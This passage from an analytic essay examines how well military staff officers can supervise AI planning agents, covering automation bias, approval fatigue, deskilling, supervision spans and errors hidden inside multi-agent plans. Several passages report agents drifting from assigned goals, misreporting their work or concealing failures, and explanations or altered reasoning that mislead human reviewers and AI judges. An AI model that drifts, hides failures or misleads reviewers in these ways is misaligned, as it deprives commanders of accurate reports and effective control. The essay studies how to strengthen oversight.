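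"Rejected" suggests a more deliberate choice than the U.S. Navy's investigation described. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. If the crew misread the display, they did not decide to distrust it, so this is an uncertain example of algorithm aversion. But it shows that human judgement can make a correct machine output useless. A rule that the human's view should always prevail would not have saved Flight 655, though it might have saved the two aircraft in 2003.

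### Is it a bias to trust a system that is nearly always right?

Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy increases the risk, citing a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. But the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy, so accuracy alone may not explain the result. People may stay alert mainly because they have recently seen the system fail.

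The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so expertise offered only partial protection. These effects are far larger than those at West Point, though the study did not isolate the effect of the ten correct suggestions.

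People can become worse at catching errors while the overall results improve. Suppose a planning tool makes a serious error in ten of every 100 plans, and officers catch seven of the ten. Three bad plans get through. A better tool makes a serious error in only one plan in 100, but officers now catch only one in five of these errors. On average, 0.8 bad plans per 100 get through. A headquarters should prefer the better tool, but it should not claim that human review is what makes the plans safe, because review now stops only one bad plan in every 500 plans, compared with 35 before.

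Whether the officers are biased depends on what "unwarranted" means. F/A-18 pilots are right to rely completely on the computer during a catapult launch. Trusting a reliable system is reasonable even when some evidence contradicts it. Suppose the agents' reports on bridges have been right 99 times in 100. They now report that the southern bridge will carry tanks, but a drone photograph shows a crack that is 20 times as likely to appear if the report is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the report is wrong rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. The report is still probably right, so an officer is not biased for believing it.

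Sending a tank battalion across without another check would still be a mistake, because a 17 per cent chance of collapse is far too high when a call to the engineers takes ten minutes. An officer should check whenever the harm from an error, multiplied by its probability, outweighs the time and risk involved in checking. By this standard, an officer can show automation bias by skipping an easy check, even if their confidence in the system is justified. The standard also permits a great deal of reliance. Air defence crews have stronger reasons than planners to follow the machine, because a missile may arrive in seconds and they could die while checking.

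The calculation requires a record from similar situations. In 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, and two of the targets were friendly aircraft. A system can correctly classify nearly all the aircraft it tracks and still be wrong in two of the 11 cases in which its crews fire. Likewise, if the agents' 99 per cent record comes from bridges with complete engineering files, it is weak evidence of their accuracy on a bridge whose load limit is missing. The officer needs to know how often the agents are right when data is missing, and a headquarters will have that figure only if someone has gone back and checked such cases.

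## Limits of attention, time and skill in supervisors

An officer can place the right amount of trust in a team of agents and still fail to catch its mistakes. Attention fades during a shift, a fast operation leaves little time for each decision, and skill fades over months or years in which software does the analysis. These limits need separate explanations because a remedy for one may not help with the others. Sleep restores attention but doesn't teach an officer how much fuel a corps burns, and even long planning experience helps little when there are only ten seconds to read a plan.

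### Watching instead of doing

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People build much of it by doing the work themselves. A planner who phones a supply unit for a missing figure may learn things they would miss by reading the figure on a screen, such as that the unit moved last night and that its commander is worried about the road.

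Compared with people who do the work themselves, people who monitor a system take in information more passively and notice its failures later. They also need time to reconstruct the situation before they can intervene. Richard and colleagues draw these findings from several decades of research, including a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as controlling drones and air traffic. The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work they automated, then calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between that rank and people's performance.

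While the automation worked, more of it meant better performance (average correlation 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, they did worse the more the system had been doing for them (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss, and two found a gain.

People's recovery from automation failures became sharply worse where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Among the six experiments that compared systems before and after that point, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation breaks down. But the individual results indicate that only two of the six experiments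 measured recovery, and both came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that the sharp decline occurs at this point, but −0.90 is a poor guide to its size.

In the river example, it is safer to have agents report on bridges, fuel and enemy movements than to have an orchestrator present three ranked courses of action. If jamming cut the headquarters off from its agents on the fourth day, an officer who had only picked the northern crossing from a ranked list would have to start planning again almost from the beginning.

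Jamieson and Skraaning, who question such rankings of automation, argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree and are essentially unpredictable. A headquarters is complex, and most of the 18 experiments used students, so the results are not a sound basis for calculating how badly officers would recover from an unexpected failure. They are still a good reason to expect a poor recovery.

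Monitoring is hard even when nothing fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments on vigilance as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An officer monitoring a planning system that is right for weeks on end faces the same problem. Managers of industrial plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer can similarly tick a box marked "assumptions reviewed" without thinking about the assumptions.

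### When agents ask for permission

Software developers have more experience of supervising AI agents than almost anyone else. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

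Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Early in a session they stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5 per cent. Researchers use the term approval fatigue for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

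Anthropic used the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. A commander about to send soldiers across a river will surely read more carefully than a paid tester, but even a much more careful reader could miss a lot, since the testers missed more than six in every seven dangerous commands.

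According to Anthropic's figures, the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Human testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the software blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 per cent of those it let through (six of 116). Adding a human reviewer after the software would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were worst at catching the commands for which a backup was needed. A headquarters could have the same problem if it uses software to check its agents' plans and a tired officer to check what the software passes.

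Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. This is the most encouraging figure for military planning, because commanders also mostly approve or reject plans rather than individual actions. People have more reason to read a plan, since plans arrive less often than commands and concern the user's own purpose. But many users may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, which takes less effort to notice than an error such as a missing load limit.

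Approving a plan can also make people less watchful afterwards. Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, describes this with Ghosh and Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on how supervision wears down the supervisor. They cite interviews and observations of experienced developers from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A commander who approved the northern crossing on the first day could similarly assume that the revised plan on the fourth day still keeps the port usable.

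Frequent interaction with an agent does not prove that a supervisor is paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said that how carefully they checked the output depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One said that even a long interaction could be mindless, as long as the final result looked right. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Better agents will make fewer errors of this kind, so users will be reminded less often to check their work.

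### Do people adapt, and does less work free their attention?

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

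Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and for many tasks the strategy is a sensible way to use limited attention. But the figures do not show how many errors the interruptions caught. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt, and people who disliked the product probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

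The strategy also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. A developer can run the program and watch it crash within minutes, while a planner may not find out that a bridge is too weak until the tanks reach it. Developers' success in adapting is therefore encouraging for tasks with quick feedback, such as checking whether a convoy has left on time, but it is much weaker evidence about a ten-day plan.

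Another hopeful argument is that agents free people's attention by reducing their workload. Kahn expects military AI, at its best, to take over technical detail and give people more time for higher-level choices, such as whether an operation complies with the law of war. A commander who no longer has to read fuel tables could spend longer considering the deaths expected at the northern bridge.

The benefit of freeing supervisors' attention depends on how they use it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers, concludes that drivers using automation have worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they turn to other tasks. In a headquarters, the other task could be supervising a second operation or another dozen agents. Automation may also free less attention than it appears to. The 2014 meta-analysis found only a weak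 tendency for automation to reduce the workload that people reported. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

The objection holds only if an armed force lets supervisors keep the freed time. If a headquarters cuts posts instead, as the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting exercises suggest it could, the remaining officers have no spare attention for higher-level choices.

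### How many agents can one person supervise?

A fully alert supervisor can still have too much to check. The span of supervision is the number of agents or outputs that one person can oversee properly, and research on supervising robots offers a way to estimate it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the result fan-out. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user last paid attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user needs to deal with the robot before leaving it again, and they call it interaction effort because most of it is thinking.

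fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a major needs five minutes to read a subagent's latest results and correct its course, and the subagent can then work for 20 minutes before its results stop being good enough. The major can supervise (5 + 20) ÷ 5 = 5 subagents, a number called the fan-out. While one subagent works for 20 minutes, the major spends five minutes on each of the other four, then returns to the first.

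The answer changes a lot with what the major does in those five minutes and how quickly the situation moves.

| What the major does | Interaction time | Neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each subagent's results | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| Also takes two minutes to recall what each one was doing | 7 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.9 |
| Checks the evidence behind the results | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 |
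| Checks the evidence while the battle is changing quickly | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.5 |

These times are invented, but they show how an officer who is said to supervise five agents might have time to read their work but not to check it. In the last row, the major can properly supervise only one subagent.

Even these figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a more realistic case, in which several agents share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks a requirement can ask the person, continue with other parts of its task or search the records for the answer, but searching takes time away from its other work. If three subagents need the major at once, two have to wait. While waiting, the supply subagent could calculate fuel for the northern route, but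 it could not finish comparing the bridges.

The formula also assumes that the major knows the neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle. The robot's ability set the upper limit, and the actual number fell further below it as the supervisor's estimate became less accurate. A supervisor with a wrong estimate either checks a robot too early, using time that another robot needed, or checks it too late, after it has sat idle.

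An agent that goes wrong may keep working, which makes the estimate harder still. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that stops when it hits a tree, so its user can see that it needs help. They also point out that a robot may approach its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a planning agent that has misread "usable" keeps producing tidy estimates for an attack that would wreck the cranes, and the major sees no sign on the screen that the agent's neglect time ran out an hour ago.

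### The arithmetic of review

Besides supervising agents, officers may have to review what the agents produce. In DASH-2, one tool produced about 6,000 options in an hour. One person would need 50 hours to read them all, even at 30 seconds each. Nobody proposes this, because the tools rank their options and an officer can start at the top. But the U.S. Air Force counted roughly 20 problems in that hour, which leaves about three minutes for each, enough to read six of about 300 options. In 30 seconds, an officer could see, for example, that an option uses the northern bridge, but not find out why none of the options uses the southern one. A ten-minute call to the engineers to ask would take up the time for more than three problems.

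The officer could instead read a random sample of the options to see how reliable the tool is. In an hour they could read 120, or 2 per cent of the total. If three in ten options were invalid, as with one of the DASH-2 tools, the officer would notice almost immediately. But if only six of the 6,000 contained a disastrous error, the sample would have about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them. Sampling can therefore reveal that a tool makes frequent errors, but it is a poor way to find a rare error before it does harm.

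The shortage of time is worst when operations are fastest. Suppose four officers review changes that the agents propose to the river plan. On a quiet day, the agents propose 12 changes an hour, so an officer can spend 20 minutes on each. During the crossing, units move, vehicles break down and the enemy reacts, and the agents propose 120 changes an hour. The same four officers now have two minutes for each change. Richard and colleagues point out that the system's rate of production determines how much each officer has to monitor.

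The officers also cannot set aside a proposal to send the last bridging unit north, because it may be worthless in fifteen minutes. Errors also do more harm at this point, because soldiers are already on the road. Replacing the four officers with more experienced ones would help less than one might hope, because in research on people who supervise vehicles or several machines from a distance, the time available was consistently among the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience.

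### When everyone approves everything

Officers who have two minutes for each change will probably approve nearly all of them, but a high approval rate can reflect either good or poor supervision. Suppose that three of every 100 changes are bad and that officers approve 97. They stop every bad change if they reject exactly those three, but only about 3 per cent of the bad changes if they reject three at random. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine.

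Once officers approve recommendations as a matter of routine, the system is in effect making the decisions, because what the corps does depends on what the system recommends and not on which officer reviews it. To detect this, a headquarters has to look at which recommendations its officers reject and why, so Richard and colleagues recommend recording both.

A commander may have good reason to let the agents decide some matters, because waiting for a signature on every swap of two fuel trucks could delay the crossing and lead to deaths. It is then better to delegate such swaps openly, with limits, and reserve officers' time for changes that move troops or affect targets. If officers must sign changes they have no time to consider, the agents have the same power without the limits, and an officer is answerable for the result.

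Without such a decision from above, people tend to decide for themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let certain commands run without an approval request. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Many officers will not have such a button, but approving requests without reading them has much the same effect.

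### The ironies of automation

Rest and extra time help only people who still know how to judge a plan. Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, described how automation can take that knowledge away. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate, which usually include emergencies. The operators then get little practice, yet they have to take over when something is wrong and the usual actions may not work. This requires more skill than running the plant by hand did.

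Bainbridge expected mental skills to fade as well as manual ones. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the greatest investment in training people. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

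Another irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this task impossible and thought an operator could at most judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. This fairly describes the position of a captain ordered to verify thousands of fuel calculations. It applies less to the commander, because commanders already had to decide whether a plan's expected deaths were acceptable before there were any agents.

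### What the colonoscopy studies measured

Bainbridge's argument included few measurements. Some of the best measurements of skill loss under AI now come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. Doctors there then worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

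The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

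The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained after the researchers accounted for age and sex. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that they mostly missed less serious growths.

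The doctors performed worse without the software, but the study cannot show whether they had lost skill or were searching less carefully. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over 27 years. They may instead have become used to a yellow box or similar mark showing them where to look. A reminder might quickly reverse that decline in attention, whereas lost skill would take practice to recover.

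A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes its three years of follow-up and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, even when working without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor got worse. This study also had weaknesses, since it covered a single centre and the team included developers of the software. Together, the two studies do not establish how large the risk is, but they contradict any claim that using AI inevitably ruins an expert's skill, including the stronger statements by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing AI degrades the overseer.

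Even if the Polish figures are right, AI may improve care overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which the share of examinations where doctors found adenomas was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with the software and lost 6 points without it, it would find adenomas in more examinations overall as long as doctors used the software in more than about 43 per cent of them. This is a strong reason for a hospital to keep the software. An army has to worry more about the times when the software is unavailable, because an enemy will try to cut its networks when it needs them most.

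### How far this applies to staff officers

The doctors' six-point fall can't be used to predict how planners' skills would change, because the tasks are too different. Finding a growth on a video is a narrow visual task that an experienced doctor has done thousands of times, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. A staff officer may plan only a few river crossings in a career, most of them in exercises, and seldom learns whether a rejected plan would have worked.

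Not all of the differences protect planners from losing skill. Someone who practises every day can miss some practice with little harm, but an officer who plans two large operations a year loses half of that year's experience if agents do the analysis for one of them. Planning also involves many skills, which may fade at different speeds. An officer might forget the format of a supply table within months but remember for decades that a crossing needs a second site in case the enemy destroys the first.

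The Polish result is most relevant to analysts who search images for vehicles or launchers, since their work closely resembles the doctors'. A force that gives them software that marks objects, as Maven does with yellow boxes, has good reason to measure how well they search without it. The evidence also gives armed forces reason to investigate whether officers are losing their skill at campaign planning, but it does not establish that they are.

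Supervisors can safely lose some skills. Kahn describes the change from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release a bomb, to guidance kits for which the operator only enters coordinates. Nobody needs to calculate release points by hand to supervise such a bomb. In the DASH-3 trial, the best tool produced twice the share of viable options that people did, which suggests that some tactical planning skills may also be safe to lose.

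Before an armed force lets a skill lapse, it can ask whether anyone needs that skill to notice the machine's errors or to take over from the machine. Officers probably don't need to add up fuel figures by hand for either purpose. Both do require knowing roughly how much fuel a corps uses in a day, because an officer without that knowledge would not notice a figure that is ten times too low. However, officers may gain that knowledge by doing the sums themselves. Someone who has worked out fuel for 20 exercises knows what a reasonable total looks like without having tried to learn it.

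### Where will senior judgement come from?

Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use AI agents for a task from the start may never build the knowledge they would need to step in. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983 about automated plants, which were relying on the skills of former manual operators that later generations could not be expected to have. A colonel who doubts a fuel figure in 2026 probably prepared such figures as a captain, but officers who have always used agents for this work will not have that experience.

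Armed forces promote most of their senior officers from within, so they can't easily hire a colonel who learned to plan elsewhere. If captains stop doing analysis now, the effect on senior judgement may not become clear for 15 years, when those captains command brigades. Rebuilding that judgement could take another 15 years, and by then many of the people who could have taught analysis would have retired.

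Only some junior staff work is worth saving for this purpose. A captain learns very little from copying a unit's figures from a spreadsheet onto a slide, but a great deal from making an estimate, defending it to a sceptical major and later seeing how wrong it was. Agents could give juniors more of this experience. A captain who now plans one crossing in a week-long exercise might work through ten with the help of agents, and see how each turns out in a simulation.

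The colonoscopy studies suggest caution about that hope. In Okumura and colleagues' study, doctors who were already good at the task learned from the software, while weaker ones did not. If captains are like the weaker doctors, agents will be most useful to officers who are already skilled and need the least help. Much may depend on whether captains have to commit to an answer before seeing the agents' version, and on how often juniors practise without agents.

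Trials with today's officers cannot settle whether officers who have never planned without agents will supervise them well. Nearly all of today's officers learned to plan before agents could do it for them, so if they supervise agents well in 2026, that is only weak evidence about later officers.

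## Errors that a reviewer of the finished plan cannot see

A rested, experienced officer with plenty of time can still approve a bad plan, because some errors do not show in the plan itself. Close reading can reveal wrong sums, missing steps and unacceptable losses, but not a report that no agent looked for or a guess that the plan presents as fact. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agent systems often divide planning, execution and evaluation among several roles, and that the interaction between these roles can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. The officer may then lack information that would have changed the decision.

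### Evidence that the agents selected

The agents examined the northern bridge more closely than the southern one, so the officer has to judge their plan on lopsided evidence. Suppose the agents made 57 searches about the northern bridge and only three about the southern, and two in three searches about each bridge produced a favourable report. The summary would then list 38 reports in favour of the northern crossing and two in favour of the southern, which would make the case for the north look overwhelming even if all 40 reports were accurate.

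The officer could notice this only by opening the full list of searches, including those that returned nothing. Checking the sources cited in the plan would not help, because those are the ones the agents found.

The evidence that agents use can matter more than how designers organise them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents discuss questions over several rounds. On questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Enlarging a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. If results depend this much on what the agents retrieve, an officer who sees only the result cannot assess a large part of the agents' work.

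### Guesses that turn into observations

The system's memory can store a conclusion without the doubt behind it, as with the southern bridge's load limit. On day 1, a drone photographs a village on the road to the port. The picture shows ten enemy tanks, but cloud hides half of the village. A tank company has about ten tanks, so an agent infers that one company is there and stores the entry "one company, 10 tanks".

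On day 3, another session reads the entry and assigns 30 tanks to the attack, which meets a common rule of thumb of three attackers to one defender. The officer checks the 3 to 1 ratio and finds the arithmetic correct. If the hidden half of the village contains another ten tanks, the real ratio is 1.5 to 1.

The plan does not mention the cloud. To learn about it, the officer would have to open the memory entry, find the session that wrote it and then open the image report from day 1. This works only if the system recorded where each entry came from at the time of writing. Richard and colleagues report that this is uncommon in practice. A second drone flight may not correct the error either. If it finds 20 tanks, the memory may contain both figures, and the system may be unable to tell which one is out of date.

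### Plans that work separately but not together

The strike subagent proposes that 24 attack helicopters hit the rail junction on day 4, because enemy reinforcements will pass through it on day 5. Each helicopter flies twice and takes on 1,250 litres of fuel per flight at a refuelling point near the river, so the raid needs 60,000 litres. The supply subagent gives tanks priority on the roads and schedules a convoy to bring 80,000 litres to the refuelling point on day 6.

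| | Fuel needed (litres) | Fuel delivered (litres) | Balance at the refuelling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 short |
| Day 6 | 0 | 80,000 | Too late for the raid |
| Whole plan | 60,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 surplus |

Each subagent's plan works for its own task. If the orchestrator compares only the totals, the commander reads that the refuelling point will receive 20,000 litres more than it needs. That surplus is real, but the helicopters cannot fly on day 4, and by day 6 the reinforcements have gone through.

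To find the conflict, the officer would have to open both subagents' results and compare them day by day. An ordinary program could do this if both results gave their dates in a standard format. Conflicting assumptions about where forces will be are harder to find. The strike subagent may assume that no friendly troops are within five kilometres of the junction, while the supply subagent plans to resupply a reconnaissance company three kilometres from it. Each subagent may leave its assumption out of the few paragraphs it returns.

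*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in programming. The researchers gave pairs of agents separate additions to the same program, after confirming that the additions could work together. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that made both additions. The paired agents could message each other, which reduced direct clashes between their code but did not make the combined program work more often. Many messages were vague or late, and agents departed from what they had agreed or misjudged what their partner was doing.

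Both models date from 2025 and the pairs had no orchestrator, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to a current planning system. The finding about messages matters more to a reviewer, because it means a lack of visible contradictions is weak evidence that the parts of a plan fit together.

### How an error gains authority

An old survey describes the road to the northern bridge as "probably passable for tanks in dry weather". The collection subagent reports that the road is passable. The supply subagent sends heavy convoys along it, the strike subagent counts on the ammunition in those convoys, and the orchestrator notes that all three subagents support the route. The forecast for day 4 is heavy rain, but the collection subagent left "probably" and "in dry weather" out of its report.

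If three independent reports are each wrong one time in five, all three will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas three repetitions of one such report will all be wrong 20 per cent of the time. The officer therefore needs to know how many original sources the agreement rests on, and has to trace the claim back through each subagent to the survey to find out.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many agents came to repeat it or rely on it. They modelled the spread like an infection. Suppose an agent reads messages from k others that have already accepted the claim. The chance that it accepts the claim in the next round is

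1 − (1 − β)^k

where β is the chance that one such message is enough. For teams built around a central agent, the best fit was β = 0.67, which makes the chance 67 per cent with one such colleague, 89 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three. The model also allows for agents that later drop the claim, but for these teams the best estimate of that rate was zero. In the end the claim reached all the agents in the centralised teams, and between 82 and 98 per cent of those in teams with other structures. The experiment shows what can happen once a false claim is in circulation. It does not show how often agents introduce one themselves.

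In the experiments by Pitre and colleagues, discussion between agents helped overall. Teams that started with a wrong majority ended with the right answer about a third of the time, while teams that started with a correct majority went wrong about 9 per cent of the time. On ethical questions, however, discussion moved 12.25 per cent of cases from right to wrong and only 3.25 per cent from wrong to right. Across all subjects, correct agents in the minority failed more than twice as often as they succeeded in changing the team's answer. Agents also reported more confidence as discussions went on, even when they were wrong, so a commander should not treat confident, unanimous agents as confirmation that the road is passable.

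### New intelligence or a misread intent?

On day 4, the agents propose moving two artillery batteries from protecting the crossing to shelling warehouses beside the quays. They may be responding to a new report of an enemy battalion in the warehouses, or they may have misread the commander's intent, and the proposal looks the same either way.

Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks, and note that testers have no general way to tell this drift from sensible adaptation. In this example, the officer could check the intelligence that arrived between the two versions of the plan. If none of it concerns the warehouses or the enemy's movements, the system has probably changed its reading of the intent. If a new report does mention the warehouses, the system may have received good intelligence and still misread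 the intent. The officer could then restate that the quays must survive, leave the new intelligence in place, and see whether the system still moves the batteries.

Delay makes the error harder to recognise. Once the corps's new priorities reach the brigades, the brigades' planning systems adjust to them. A brigade commander then receives a reasonable plan for shelling the warehouses and has no reason to ask whether the corps commander wanted them shelled.

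### Two staffs, two plans

A reviewer who sees only one plan may not be able to tell how close the choice was, because the same request can produce different plans. If the corps submitted the same request 20 times, 12 plans might cross in the north, six in the south and two by ferry. A commander who sees one northern plan may think the choice was clear, while a neighbouring headquarters with the same information prepares for a southern crossing.

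The officer could read the whole log without discovering that results vary between runs, because the log covers only the run that took place. The officer can see the variation only by running the request several more times, with the memory reset to the same starting point each time. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. An armed force that tries two systems once each and buys the one that did better may therefore be choosing by luck.

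### What staff sections caught by arguing

A human staff would probably discover the fuel conflict at a meeting. The officer planning the raid asks for 60,000 litres on day 4, and the supply officer replies that the convoy cannot arrive before day 6. Neither has to review the whole plan. The supply officer objects because people will blame the supply section if the helicopters have no fuel.

Staff sections also have different contacts. The supply officer talks to transport units and the intelligence officer to reconnaissance units, so a mistake in one section's information may not appear in the other's. When the intelligence officer reports one tank company in the village, the officer planning the attack can ask whether anyone has seen the whole village. These discussions take time, which is one reason armed forces want agents, but they also expose assumptions that nobody wrote down.

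Calling one subagent the supply officer does not recreate this check. Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors, which suggests that they shared blind spots. Subagents that read the same memory also share any errors in it, so they can criticise one another's plans at length while all assuming that the village contains ten tanks.

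### Explanations written by the system

An officer who asks the system to explain its plan may not discover an error, because the system writes the explanation from the same information as the plan. If the plan wrongly assumes that the enemy has one company of ten tanks, and the officer asks why 30 tanks are enough, the system will answer that the enemy has only ten. The answer is coherent and accurately describes the reasoning, but it repeats the error. A human planner can make the same mistake, but a commander can compare that planner's answer with one from another section.

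*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article from LASR, a British AI security research programme, warns that machine-written explanations can hide a system's real reasons or its flaws. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents also sometimes misreport their own work, for example by giving reasons that did not drive their actions or by concealing failures.

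A well-written explanation can make review worse. Some studies that Richard and colleagues cite found that explanations increased people's over-reliance, especially when the explanations merely made an answer seem more plausible. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but none of its actions, and the false-positive rate of the AI models judging its work rose by up to 90 per cent.

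Explanations are still useful as a guide to what to check. If the system names the image report from day 1, the officer can open the picture and see the cloud. The officer can then judge from the picture instead of relying on the system's account of it.

### How often do teams of agents fail?

Most measured failure rates come from civilian tasks such as programming, exam questions and financial analysis. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that popular multi-agent systems failed at between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what others told them or checked the results poorly. The models tested are now several generations old, so these figures are out of date.

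In the more recent experiments by Pitre and colleagues, 3,543 of 7,300 runs, or about 49 per cent, ended with a wrong result. Most of the agents ran on freely downloadable models, some of them very small, so this rate does not apply to the best systems of late 2026. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of both failed and successful discussions, but agents held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60 per cent of the failures and only 8 per cent of the successes. The agents failed to correct or recover from an error in 94.9 per cent of the 3,211 failed discussions that the team classified. The main danger for a planning system may therefore be that when a subagent miscounts tanks, nothing later in the process corrects the count.

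Results also depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several types of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, teams with an orchestrator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every type of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A campaign plan involves both kinds of work. Subagents can estimate fuel and enemy strength separately, but the date of the raid depends on the convoy, which depends on the tanks ahead of it on the road. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget in the experiment, so each agent in a team had less to work with, but a headquarters could give its agents more.

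Better models alone may not remove the problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes tests of eight leading models in a setting where a model lost nothing by helping another agent, and concludes that greater intelligence alone will not solve coordination. Explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the performance of the models that lacked the competence to cooperate.

### Do human staffs do any better?

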